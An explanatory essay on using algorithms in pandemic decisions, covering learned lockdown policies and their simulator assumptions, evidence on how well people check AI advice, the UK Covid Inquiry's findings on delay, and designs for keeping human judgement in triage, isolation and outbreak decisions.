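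The comparison between the controllers has a similar problem, because they discount the future at different rates. As published, both use a discount factor of γ = 0.95, but the threshold controller applies it every day and the Q-learning controller every ten days. A patient in intensive care 30 days from now therefore counts for 21 per cent as much as a patient today under the threshold controller, and 86 per cent as much under the Q-learning controller. A lockdown loses points immediately and frees beds weeks later, so heavier discounting lowers its value for the threshold controller. This may explain some of the difference in the controllers' scores, which Iannucci and colleagues attribute to the Q-learning controller's flexibility and more efficient search.

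### Does that amount to beating history?

Nobody can observe how many patients England would have had under the learned policies, so Iannucci and colleagues calculated the number with the same kind of model that the controllers were trained in. They fitted its transmission rates to the whole series of intensive-care data. When they entered the government's actual decisions, the model closely reproduced the real curve. But a model can reproduce the data it was fitted to and still be wrong about what would have happened under other decisions.

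With the daily rates printed in the paper, about half of all unvaccinated infected people would go to intensive care, which is far too many. This may be a misprint. If not, the model can match the number of patients only by having far too few infections, so it would also underestimate how much immunity the population was building up.

The model also assumes that people's response to each level of restriction never changes. Each level has one transmission rate, so a fourth lockdown works as well as the first. The model ignores the possibility that people will tire of the rules, or stay home voluntarily because the hospitals are full. The rates also don't account for the more contagious Alpha variant, which spread in England during the test period. A policy that switches restrictions on and off often relies heavily on these assumptions.

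Searching many plans makes such errors worse. Suppose 1,000 plans would each lead to 1,000 deaths, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about 100. The plan that looks best will have an estimate of about 680 deaths, just by luck. Searching more plans would produce an even lower estimate.

The government was also at a disadvantage because Iannucci and colleagues scored it on goals they had chosen years later. They acknowledge this, and add that their controllers could jump between levels in a way that real authorities might have avoided.

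Past data cannot show whether a learned policy would choose restrictions well. Thirty decisions between four levels allow about 10¹⁸ sequences, and England's records cover only one. If the learned policy would have ordered a lockdown in late September 2020, when the government did not, the records after that date describe a different epidemic from the one the policy would have faced. Eva's designers avoided this problem because the system chose travellers at random within each group, but governments imposed lockdowns when cases were rising and people were already becoming more careful, so the records mix the effects of lockdowns with those of voluntary caution.

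Comparing countries helps only if they are alike in other ways. A government could learn more by introducing a mild measure in randomly chosen regions first, though travel between regions would make its effect harder to measure.

### How well are the effects of restrictions known?

A simulator needs a figure for how much each restriction reduces transmission, and researchers have disagreed about these figures since 2020. The best-known estimates come from Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who studied 11 European countries up to early May 2020. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of the British models, quotes their two main findings, that the measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths and that lockdowns had reduced transmission by 81 per cent (range 75 to 87). It also quotes their caveat that they could not identify the effects of the other measures separately,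 because governments had introduced them so close together.

In an invented example, a country bans large events, closes its schools and locks down, all within ten days, and Rt falls from 3 to 0.8. The lockdown alone may have cut transmission by 73 per cent, or each of the three measures may have cut it by 36 per cent. Because the measures came so close together and the delay between infection and death varies, it is hard to tell from death counts which explanation is right. A program trained on the first explanation would start with a lockdown, while one trained on the second would often try the milder measures first.

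*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* argues that the model used by Flaxman and colleagues favoured the first explanation from the start. The model allowed Rt to change only when a government introduced a measure, and its starting assumptions favoured a few large changes over several small ones. When estimated with a more flexible method, UK infections appeared to be falling before the full lockdown began.

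Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that Rt falls even without restrictions as people become immune, so a model that ignores immunity overestimates the effect of restrictions. They are right in principle, but immunity has little effect early in an epidemic. If 5 per cent of people have been infected, immunity lowers Rt by about 5 per cent, which explains very little of a fall from 3 to below 1.

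Other researchers tried to separate the effects of the measures by studying more countries, which had introduced them in different orders. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, found that closing schools and universities, closing businesses and limiting gatherings each had a considerable effect, and that a stay-at-home order added comparatively little. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020) reports that such estimates changed little under different data and disease parameters, provided the model allowed for random variation in transmission.

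A rapid British review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found 22 studies of national lockdowns, 21 of which were modelling studies. According to the review, modelling studies cannot establish whether a measure works.

There is good reason to believe that the restrictions of spring 2020 together reduced transmission a great deal, but much less is known about how much each one contributed. This is a problem for learning systems, because the most ambitious ones choose among individual measures. One system in the review by Liu and colleagues sets nine measures, each at one of four levels, so its recommendations depend on the separate effect of each measure, which is the hardest thing to estimate.

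### The value judgement in the reward

Even a perfect simulator could not say which policy is best. Suppose policy A leads to 1,000 deaths and costs €10 billion, and policy B leads to 3,000 deaths and costs €4 billion. A prevents 2,000 more deaths for an extra €6 billion:

6 billion / 2,000 = 3 million per death prevented

Option A is better only if preventing a death is worth more than €3 million. If it prevents half as many deaths as the modellers thought, the threshold rises to €6 million. A government that values preventing a death at €4 million should then choose option B. A program trained to maximise a single score contains a value for preventing a death, whether or not its designers meant to choose one.

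Some designers choose their weights with little explanation. Liu and colleagues describe a study that gave a weight of 1 to each infection and each day of lockdown in a region, and 2.5 to each death. If 1 in 100 infected people dies, 100 infections count for 100 points and the resulting death for 2.5, so leaving out deaths would hardly change the policy. Arango and Pelov adjusted the weight on overcrowded intensive care by hand over many trial runs. Nguyen and Prokopenko, by contrast, made the trade-off explicit by repeating their analysis with a healthy year of life valued at $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000.

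Small changes in a weight can have large effects. In the example by Colas and colleagues, which weights the economy from 0 to 1, one program locked the Paris region down permanently when the weight was below about 0.2, and never did so when it was above about 0.8. Who should set such a weight is a political question, and choosing an algorithm does not settle it.

### Simulating the public with language models

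A more realistic simulator would let people respond to the epidemic and to the rules. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, built such a simulator, called GABLE, and tested it on COVID-19 in France. They started with diaries in which French people recorded their contacts on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each week, a language model received a person's age and diary, the restrictions in force and the state of the epidemic, and predicted which contacts the person would keep. These predictions set the contact rates between age groups in an epidemic model. In forecasts, the language model used the epidemic model's predicted hospital admissions as input for the following week.

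The results were plausible. Before the pandemic, people had about 12.7 contacts a day. For the first lockdown, three language models gave between 3.2 and 3.7, close to the 3.4 estimated from mobility data. Mao and colleagues then forecast hospital admissions from 13 starting points in the autumn of 2020. Over horizons of up to four weeks, GABLE's forecast error score was about half that of the same epidemic model with mobility data. One week ahead, it did no better than a simple statistical method. When the researchers gave GABLE the restrictions that would follow, its average error grew from 2.8 per cent after one week to 21.7 per cent after four.

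This is a good start for a system with no direct data on how people behaved in the pandemic. But the epidemic model included a correction factor that scaled all contacts up or down to match past hospital admissions. With that factor, even unchanged pre-pandemic contact rates came within about 2 per cent of total admissions, so a good match with the total is weak evidence that the language model understood behaviour. Admissions by age, which the researchers had held back, were a harder test. On these, GABLE did better than the pre-pandemic contact rates but not consistently better than mobility data.

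The language models also disagreed with one another, with averages for the second lockdown ranging from 4.0 to 5.8 contacts a day. If transmission is proportional to contacts, that is the difference between a shrinking epidemic, with an Rt of 0.8, and a growing one, with an Rt of 1.17. In France, the correction factor could compensate for much of this disagreement, but in the first weeks of a new disease there would be little hospital data on which to base the correction.

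GABLE might also have been reproducing the French lockdowns from its training data instead of predicting them. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found similar results whether they removed further clues or identified the episode. They accept that this cannot rule out an influence from training and that only a new epidemic would provide a clean test.

GABLE can also calculate what would have happened under other restrictions. It estimates that France would have had 46 per cent more admissions over the next four weeks if the country had kept its late-October measures instead of locking down. No record exists to check this estimate. Mao and colleagues say that GABLE's accuracy under the real restrictions supports the method but does not show that any single estimate of this kind is correct. A learning program would make this problem worse, because it would search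 for restrictions that the simulated public responds to unusually well, and some of those responses would be quirks of the language model.

### A use that does not require trust

Learned policies can still be useful if people treat them as suggestions. Governments usually ask modellers to compare a handful of existing plans, and a program can find others. For the Paris region, programs by Colas and colleagues found two quite different strategies. One breaks the first wave early and then keeps infections low with lockdowns of a week or two. The other lets the wave grow and then breaks it with a single lockdown of a few weeks, which costs less money but leads to more deaths.

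Colas and colleagues think such algorithms should never replace decision-makers. Their toolbox displays a Pareto front instead of recommending one policy. This is the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Users can change the weight on the economy with a slider, or set a maximum number of deaths, and watch the policy and the epidemic change. A minister can see how much a lower death toll would cost the economy before deciding how much preventing a death is worth. These cost estimates are only as reliable as the simulator, so the display should also show how the front moves if lockdowns work less well than assumed.

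Other modellers can then test an interesting plan outside the simulator that produced it. For example, they could try the English study's advice, to act slightly earlier and relax earlier, in a simulation of individual people who tire of the rules, with a range of values for the effect of each restriction. If the advantage disappears, the officials have lost only some computing time. If it holds, they could publish the plan as a set of thresholds. The threshold controller scored almost as well as the Q-learning controller at the lowest weight, and people can read three thresholds more easily than a table with 800 entries.

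## How good are people at checking algorithms, and at deciding without them?

A minister who can read a set of thresholds must also notice when they are wrong, and many governments assume that officials can do this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most people cannot provide the protection these policies rely on.

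### Why checking is hard

Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green thinks correcting an algorithm is harder than making the prediction oneself. A nurse without a triage tool only has to judge the patient, but to overrule a tool she also has to judge whether it has missed something, often without knowing how it reached its rating.

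Automation bias also makes it harder for people to check algorithms. A nurse may overlook a deteriorating patient because no alarm went off (an error of omission), or send home a patient who is struggling to breathe because the tool rated him low-risk (an error of commission). Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

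People can also intervene too much. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

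Most of this evidence comes from courts and police forces rather than hospitals. A judge may also detain someone for a good reason that the algorithm doesn't account for, so an override isn't always a mistake. But this hardly explains the difference between Black and white defendants. Green mentions a more encouraging case, a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. This suggests that checking can work in some places, but an agency can't assume that it will.

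Green also objects that oversight shifts blame onto people with little power. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because facial recognition software had matched him to a suspect, and the match was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had put the system into use. A hospital could shift blame onto a nurse in the same way if it bought a poor tool, gave her two minutes per patient and disciplined her when she missed an error.

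*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of calling a system safe because it has a "human in the loop", without evidence that this person improves its decisions.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Doctors should be better able than police officers to check a tool's advice, because they can compare it with the patient's symptoms and scans. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

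The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased version predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

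| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

The harm from bad advice was therefore about four times the benefit from good advice. On these figures, advice without explanations improves diagnosis overall only if the model is biased for fewer than about one patient in five (2.9/14.2). An ordinary model may well meet that condition, but a model that misclassifies a new disease as a familiar one may not meet it during the first wave.

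The explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from the biased model. The gain of 2.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the highlighted areas were sometimes obviously irrelevant. In one of these images, published by the University of Michigan, the model had used the collarbones and vertebrae, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Seeing an AI model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5 per cent, and this further gain was not statistically significant.

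Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases in an online survey, and the clinicians had only a few cases to learn how the model behaved. A doctor who has used a tool for months may know its weaknesses, but a new disease would change those weaknesses, and she would have to learn them again.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate such advice critically, and they were free to ignore the model and use other sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for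 those who received the unaltered advice.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice that is mostly right. In late 2023, American researchers gave some doctors access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, and left others with only their normal resources. *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports median scores of about 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored more than 15 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 probably missed much of the benefit because they kept their own diagnosis when the model gave a different one, or didn't ask it the right questions.

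The second of these problems is severe among people without medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever source they normally would. In a pandemic, many people with a cough would consult such a model before they called a doctor, so testing the model alone would be a poor way to predict how many of them get the right help.

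### When combinations beat both

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences between these results in standard deviations to compare experiments with different tasks and scores.

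| Comparison | Average difference for the combination |
|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 better |
| With whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse |
| With the better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 better |
| With the better of the two, when that was the AI | 0.54 worse |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

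One research team used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help.

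If the errors of people and AI are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a bird is 0.19 × 0.27, or 5 per cent, so someone who always picked the right answer when one was available would score 95 per cent. The participants came close to this score by choosing well between the two answers. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88 per cent, but the participants scored far lower because they could not tell which answer to trust.

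The type of task also mattered. The human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people had to choose between set options, as they do in triage. They seemed to gain 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

A better model can improve the final decision even if a reviewer's mistakes undo more of its advantage. In the meta-analysis, when the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone but beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations, more than the overall average. Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to worse outcomes therefore doesn't follow from the meta-analysis.

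The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, objects that the design of many experiments kept people from learning how best to work with the AI. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but people also learn slowly in a pandemic, because a nurse who sends someone home on a tool's advice may never hear what happened to the patient.

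### When a review adds errors

Whether it makes sense to check every recommendation depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a health service's software makes 10,000 recommendations a day, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, but they also overturn 2 per cent of the sound ones:

wrong recommendations that reviewers miss = 100 × 0.5 = 50

sound recommendations that they overturn = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

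total errors = 248

The review raises the number of errors from 100 to 248, although the reviewers accept 98 per cent of sound recommendations. At two minutes per recommendation, it also takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of these that reviewers catch and w the share of sound ones they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors if the ones it removes outnumber the ones it adds:

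e × c > (1 − e) × w

e > w / (c + w)

Here the threshold is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8 per cent. With a tool that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the reviewers would help only if they overturned fewer than about one in 200 sound recommendations, down from one in 50.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 248 |
| 5% | 500 | 440 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 680 |

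A review that does harm in normal times can therefore become useful when a new variant makes the tool less accurate, but only if the reviewers still catch half of the errors. If they recognise just 20 per cent of the new errors, a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time produces 590 errors with review and 500 without.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they rarely are. If every recommendation is to send a patient home, the reviewers keep 198 healthy patients in hospital and stop 50 sick ones from leaving. Most hospitals with enough beds and staff would accept this, since the review is worthwhile if wrongly sending a patient home does more than four times as much harm as wrongly keeping one in. But if every recommendation is to isolate someone as infected, the same reviewers spare 50 uninfected people from isolation and release 198 infected ones.

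### How late were the decisions of 2020?

An automated tool should be compared with the people it assists or replaces, who also make mistakes. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported on how the UK's four governments had decided on restrictions. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* described the response as repeatedly "too little, too late". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reported that the Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and noted that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had not chaired any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee.

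By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government advised people to limit their contacts from 16 March and ordered a lockdown from 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It added that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced the pre-lockdown restrictions sooner.

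The delay in March was partly due to a lack of data. There were too few tests to show how far the virus had spread, and an algorithm that relied on the same counts would also have reacted late. Lack of data is a much weaker excuse for the delays in the autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Ministers in Northern Ireland chose four weeks of restrictions when their advisers had recommended six. England imposed weak measures despite warnings, then locked down on 5 November. All four governments also failed to act on the Alpha variant until infections had reached critical levels.

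People did better at other times. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn, and the Inquiry found that this avoided a nationwide lockdown. In 2021, all four governments postponed planned relaxations when the Delta variant arrived, to give more people time to get vaccinated. The Inquiry also rejected the criticism that they had been wrong to lock down in March 2020, concluding that without a lockdown the loss of life would have been unacceptable.

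### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is less certain than its findings about delay. The Inquiry stated that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. The estimate comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In Spiked's *‘The Covid inquiry is a waste of time and of £200million’* (2025), Michael Simmons objected that a model cannot "establish" what would have happened, and pointed to other modelling in which the first wave peaked before the lockdown.

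The statistics regulator agreed with part of this criticism. Humpherson (2026), who heads the regulator, wrote to the Inquiry that its wording overstated how certain the 48 per cent figure was. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The model therefore estimated their combined effect, but the Inquiry's executive summary attributed all of it to the mandatory lockdown.

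Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied that the original paper had not made this clear and that the body of the report does discuss the uncertainty of models. He added that the case for an earlier lockdown rested on a consensus of the evidence, so the omission did not change the overall finding.

The estimated number of deaths prevented depends greatly on how fast the virus was spreading during one week in March, when few people could get a test. In 2020, Ferguson said that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown, as The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported. With infections doubling every three and a half days, the epidemic would, by a rough calculation, have been a quarter of the size if it had stopped growing a week sooner, a reduction of 75 per cent. A reduction of 48 per cent corresponds to a doubling time of about seven days. If voluntary caution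 had already slowed the virus, an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented fewer deaths.

The autumn findings are stronger evidence about how governments decide, because the advice was recorded before the outcome. They also suggest that a better forecast would not always have helped. The Welsh ministers who waited 18 days already had a recommendation, and they could have ignored one from an algorithm just as easily.

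### Human forecasters against models

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison between people and models, since both sets of predictions are made before the outcome is known. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths during the winter of 2020–21. They combined the answers into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of models submitted by other teams to a public forecasting hub. The score they used penalises intervals for being too wide and for missing the true number.

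For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11 per cent lower than the ensemble's, but for deaths it was 26 per cent higher. A likely reason is that models can calculate deaths from earlier infections, whereas new cases also depend on holidays, new rules and the public mood, which people follow in the news. However, the crowd was overconfident and made its forecast intervals too narrow.

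In the summer of 2021, Bosse and colleagues ran a follow-up study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*. The crowd predicted cases and deaths about as well as the ensemble, though the result depended on the scoring method.

These results show that epidemic models had no general advantage over well-informed people in forecasting cases. They don't show that a minister's intuition is as good as a model, because the researchers averaged many people's forecasts, which removes much of the individual error, and the participants could probably look up published models too. A health department with a few weeks of data and no reliable model could sensibly ask twenty people who follow the outbreak for their forecasts and use the median.

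### Which comparison to make

Suppose the staff in the review example would get 3 per cent of decisions wrong without any software. The health service then has three options:

| Who decides | Errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 300 |
| Software, with staff reviewing every recommendation | 248 |
| Software alone | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matches the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The reviewed system does worse than the software alone, so adding reviewers does harm, but it does better than the staff alone, so adding software does good. A hospital that would never let software discharge patients by itself should compare the reviewed system with the staff alone. It should not reject the tool because the reviewed system does worse than an option the hospital has ruled out.

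The comparison also has to use the staff who would actually be on duty. In the first weeks of a surge, these may be tired nurses borrowed from other wards, who make more mistakes than specialists in a quiet month. If the hospital tested the tool against specialists, it may underestimate how much the tool would help, though the borrowed nurses would probably also be worse at catching its errors.

### The case for keeping a person involved

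Most experiments measure average accuracy, but oversight may be valuable for other reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, they also find and correct individual errors. At the most demanding, people and AI together do better than either alone. The meta-analysis tested only the most demanding level, so its negative result doesn't show that people are useless as a backup.

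A human reserve is most valuable in situations the designers didn't foresee. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because people there understood that COVID-19 had changed what a fever meant. No one could have predicted the need for that decision from a count of the model's errors in 2019.

In the review example, checking adds 148 errors on a normal day. Suppose a software fault makes half of the recommendations wrong, and that without reviewers nobody would notice for six days. Reviewers who raise the alarm at the end of the first day prevent about 25,000 errors over the other five days, as many as they add in 169 normal days (25,000/148). So the review reduces the total number of errors if such a fault occurs more than about twice a year. If it occurs once in ten years, the health service needs a way to notice it that adds fewer errors, such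 as checking a small sample each day.

Green points out that automation can weaken people's skills, which makes them less able to take over when it fails. A nurse who has followed a triage tool for three years may struggle to work without it, and the tool is likely to fail on a day when the department is full.

The other main argument for human involvement is accountability. Someone whom a health department orders to isolate for ten days can reasonably expect an official to listen to their objection and have the power to cancel the order. Appeals can also correct errors, as they did for thousands of Israelis who were wrongly told to isolate. Green objects that a right to appeal helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and that the correction comes after the harm. Israel's overloaded hotline supports his second point, but that is a reason to answer appeals faster,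 since the wrong orders would have stood without them.

Accountability of this kind is different from having someone to blame for a mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. It is fair to hold an official accountable for her decisions if she can see the evidence, cancel an order and report a faulty rule to someone who will change it. If she has 48 seconds per order and no way to stop the software, the people who set up the system should be accountable for most of its errors.

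## How can human judgement be built into the chain of decisions?

An official who has to approve an isolation order every 48 seconds cannot judge them all. She could judge some well if the health department decided in advance which ones need her attention. Four criteria can guide that choice: whether the decision is reversible, how urgent it is, whether it depends on value judgements, and whether conditions are now outside the range in which developers tested the tool.

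| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Time | Does it turn on values? | When do conditions leave the tested range? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a possible outbreak | A false alarm, yes; a discarded signal, no | Hours | Slightly | When a disease causes unfamiliar symptoms | Software raises and sorts alerts; people dismiss them |
| Triage score | An admission, yes; a discharge, often not | Minutes | Partly: how many needless admissions are worth one missed patient? | In the first weeks of a new disease or variant | Software can move a patient up the list; a nurse or doctor sends patients home |
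| Isolation notice | Officials can cancel it but cannot return the lost days | Hours | Yes: how many uninfected people may stay home to stop one infection? | When a variant or a vaccine changes the risk | Officials set the threshold, software sends notices, and a test or quick appeal can end isolation |
| School closure | Schools can reopen, but pupils have lost the lessons | Days | Strongly | When a variant, a vaccine or fatigue changes what a closure achieves | Ministers decide, or agree on a threshold that expires |

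The two possible outcomes of a decision often need different amounts of human checking. Because a missed signal does more harm than a false alarm, software can raise an alert by itself, but only a person should dismiss one. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, according to Antena 3, data analysis helped authorities to send medical supplies early to high-risk areas. Supplies can be redirected, so the decision to send them needs less checking than the decision to discharge a patient from hospital.

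Decisions that involve values don't need a person every time, because officials can decide once how much needless isolation is acceptable and software can apply that limit to thousands of cases. The fourth test, whether conditions are still within the tested range, should take priority over the others. If they aren't, the software should stop acting alone until someone has checked it again, however quick or reversible its decisions are.

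### Handing over the uncertain cases

A program can defer a case to a person when its output is uncertain. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists uncertainty thresholds, risk levels and sensitive contexts as possible triggers.

A simple rule compares the expected harm of each option. Suppose a hospital assigns 100 points to sending home a patient who then deteriorates, and 5 to admitting one who would have been fine at home. An assessment by a nurse counts as 1 point, which covers her time and her occasional mistakes. If the tool estimates the risk of deterioration at p, the expected harm is:

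sending the patient home = 100 × p

admitting the patient = 5 × (1 − p)

asking the nurse = 1

The program chooses the option with the lowest score. It sends patients home if their risk is below 1 per cent, admits them if it is above 80 per cent and refers everyone in between to the nurse. At a risk of 3 per cent, for example, discharge would score 3 points and admission 4.85, both higher than the score for referral, so the nurse sees the patient.

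The nurse's time is scarcer in a surge, so the hospital might raise the score for an assessment from 1 point to 4. The patient with a 3 per cent risk would then go home without seeing her. Above about 4.8 points, the program would refer no patients to her. If the hospital leaves the score at 1, more cases may reach her than she can handle. The Alan Turing Institute warns of bottlenecks, delays, tired reviewers and automation bias in such systems.

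The rule also depends on good calibration. If a new virus makes the true risk five times the predicted one, a patient rated at 0.8 per cent has a 4 per cent risk, and the program still sends the patient home. A prediction can look certain even when the training data contain no similar patients. The hospital therefore needs a trigger from outside the model, such as a health department's announcement of a new virus, that sends every case to a person. With 200 patients a day and ten minutes for each, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours of work a day, or about four extra nurses on eight-hour shifts. Without a plan for finding those nurses, the hospital will probably ignore the trigger.

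### Queues that cannot refuse anyone

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes another design, for humanitarian aid, in which software may decide who comes first by building "a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak thinks technology should change aid work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, and slowly where it means a person loses their aid.

Nowak's main example of the danger is a cash programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to rank rural households. It was meant to reach the poorest 29 per cent but missed 53 per cent of them. Older methods also miss many people. Nowak cites a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, each of which missed at least 44 per cent of its intended recipients.

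Nowak tested his model on 5.6 million artificial sessions for which he had fixed the correct answers beforehand. The model passed all 16 of his checks, but he has not yet trained it on real data. The checks show that the software can recover a known pattern, but they do not show whether reviewers working through its queue make good decisions.

A team that uses a queue can still refuse people in practice by never reaching them. In the earlier example of a team that can investigate 40 of its 65 daily alerts, new alerts may rank above the waiting ones every morning. The team could investigate 34 alerts in order of rank and choose the other six at random from the remaining 31. Each low-ranked alert would then have about a one in five chance of a visit that day. The random visits would also show how often the ranking is wrong, as Eva's learning tests did in Greece. A maximum waiting time would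 help too, if the team has enough staff to meet it.

England's use of QCovid came close to a queue-only design, because only doctors could remove people from the list.

### Adding a second reader

A person and the software can each examine the same case separately, with someone looking again when their readings differ. This works best if the person forms a view before seeing the software's answer. A doctor who sees wrong advice first may adopt it, as the experiments with biased models showed.

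*Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations* offers the closest evidence from outbreaks. The study covers 476 patients in 172 hospital outbreaks defined by genetic sequencing. Investigators had found a transmission route for 292 of them. An algorithm found the same route for 223 of these patients but missed it for the other 69. It also suggested plausible routes for 18 patients for whom the investigators had found none.

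| Who looks for the route | Patients with a suggested route |
|---|---|
| Investigators alone | 292 of 476 (61%) |
| Algorithm alone, not counting 4 alternative routes | 241 of 476 (51%) |
| Investigators, with the algorithm as second reader | 310 of 476 (65%) |

The algorithm would have been a poor replacement for the investigators but could have been a useful addition to their work. The gain is uncertain because a plausible route may be wrong. The algorithm also suggested 15 additional routes for patients whose route it had matched. With the 18 new routes and the four alternatives, a hospital would have had 37 suggestions to check and could have found at most 18 missing links.

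The evidence is stronger outside epidemics. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, with a system in which software assigned most X-rays to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two. In the first results, from about 80,000 women, the software-guided system found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard screening, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. But breast cancer changes slowly and screening programmes have decades of images to learn from, whereas a new virus can change quickly and has no such record.

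### Naming someone who can switch the tool off

A nurse can correct a tool's rating of one patient, but she sees too few patients to notice that the tool is getting worse. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which tracks the tool's behaviour over many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. They also describe a further layer that enforces regulations and contracts. They stress that an organisation has to assign these jobs explicitly, and that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when to act and has the power to do so.

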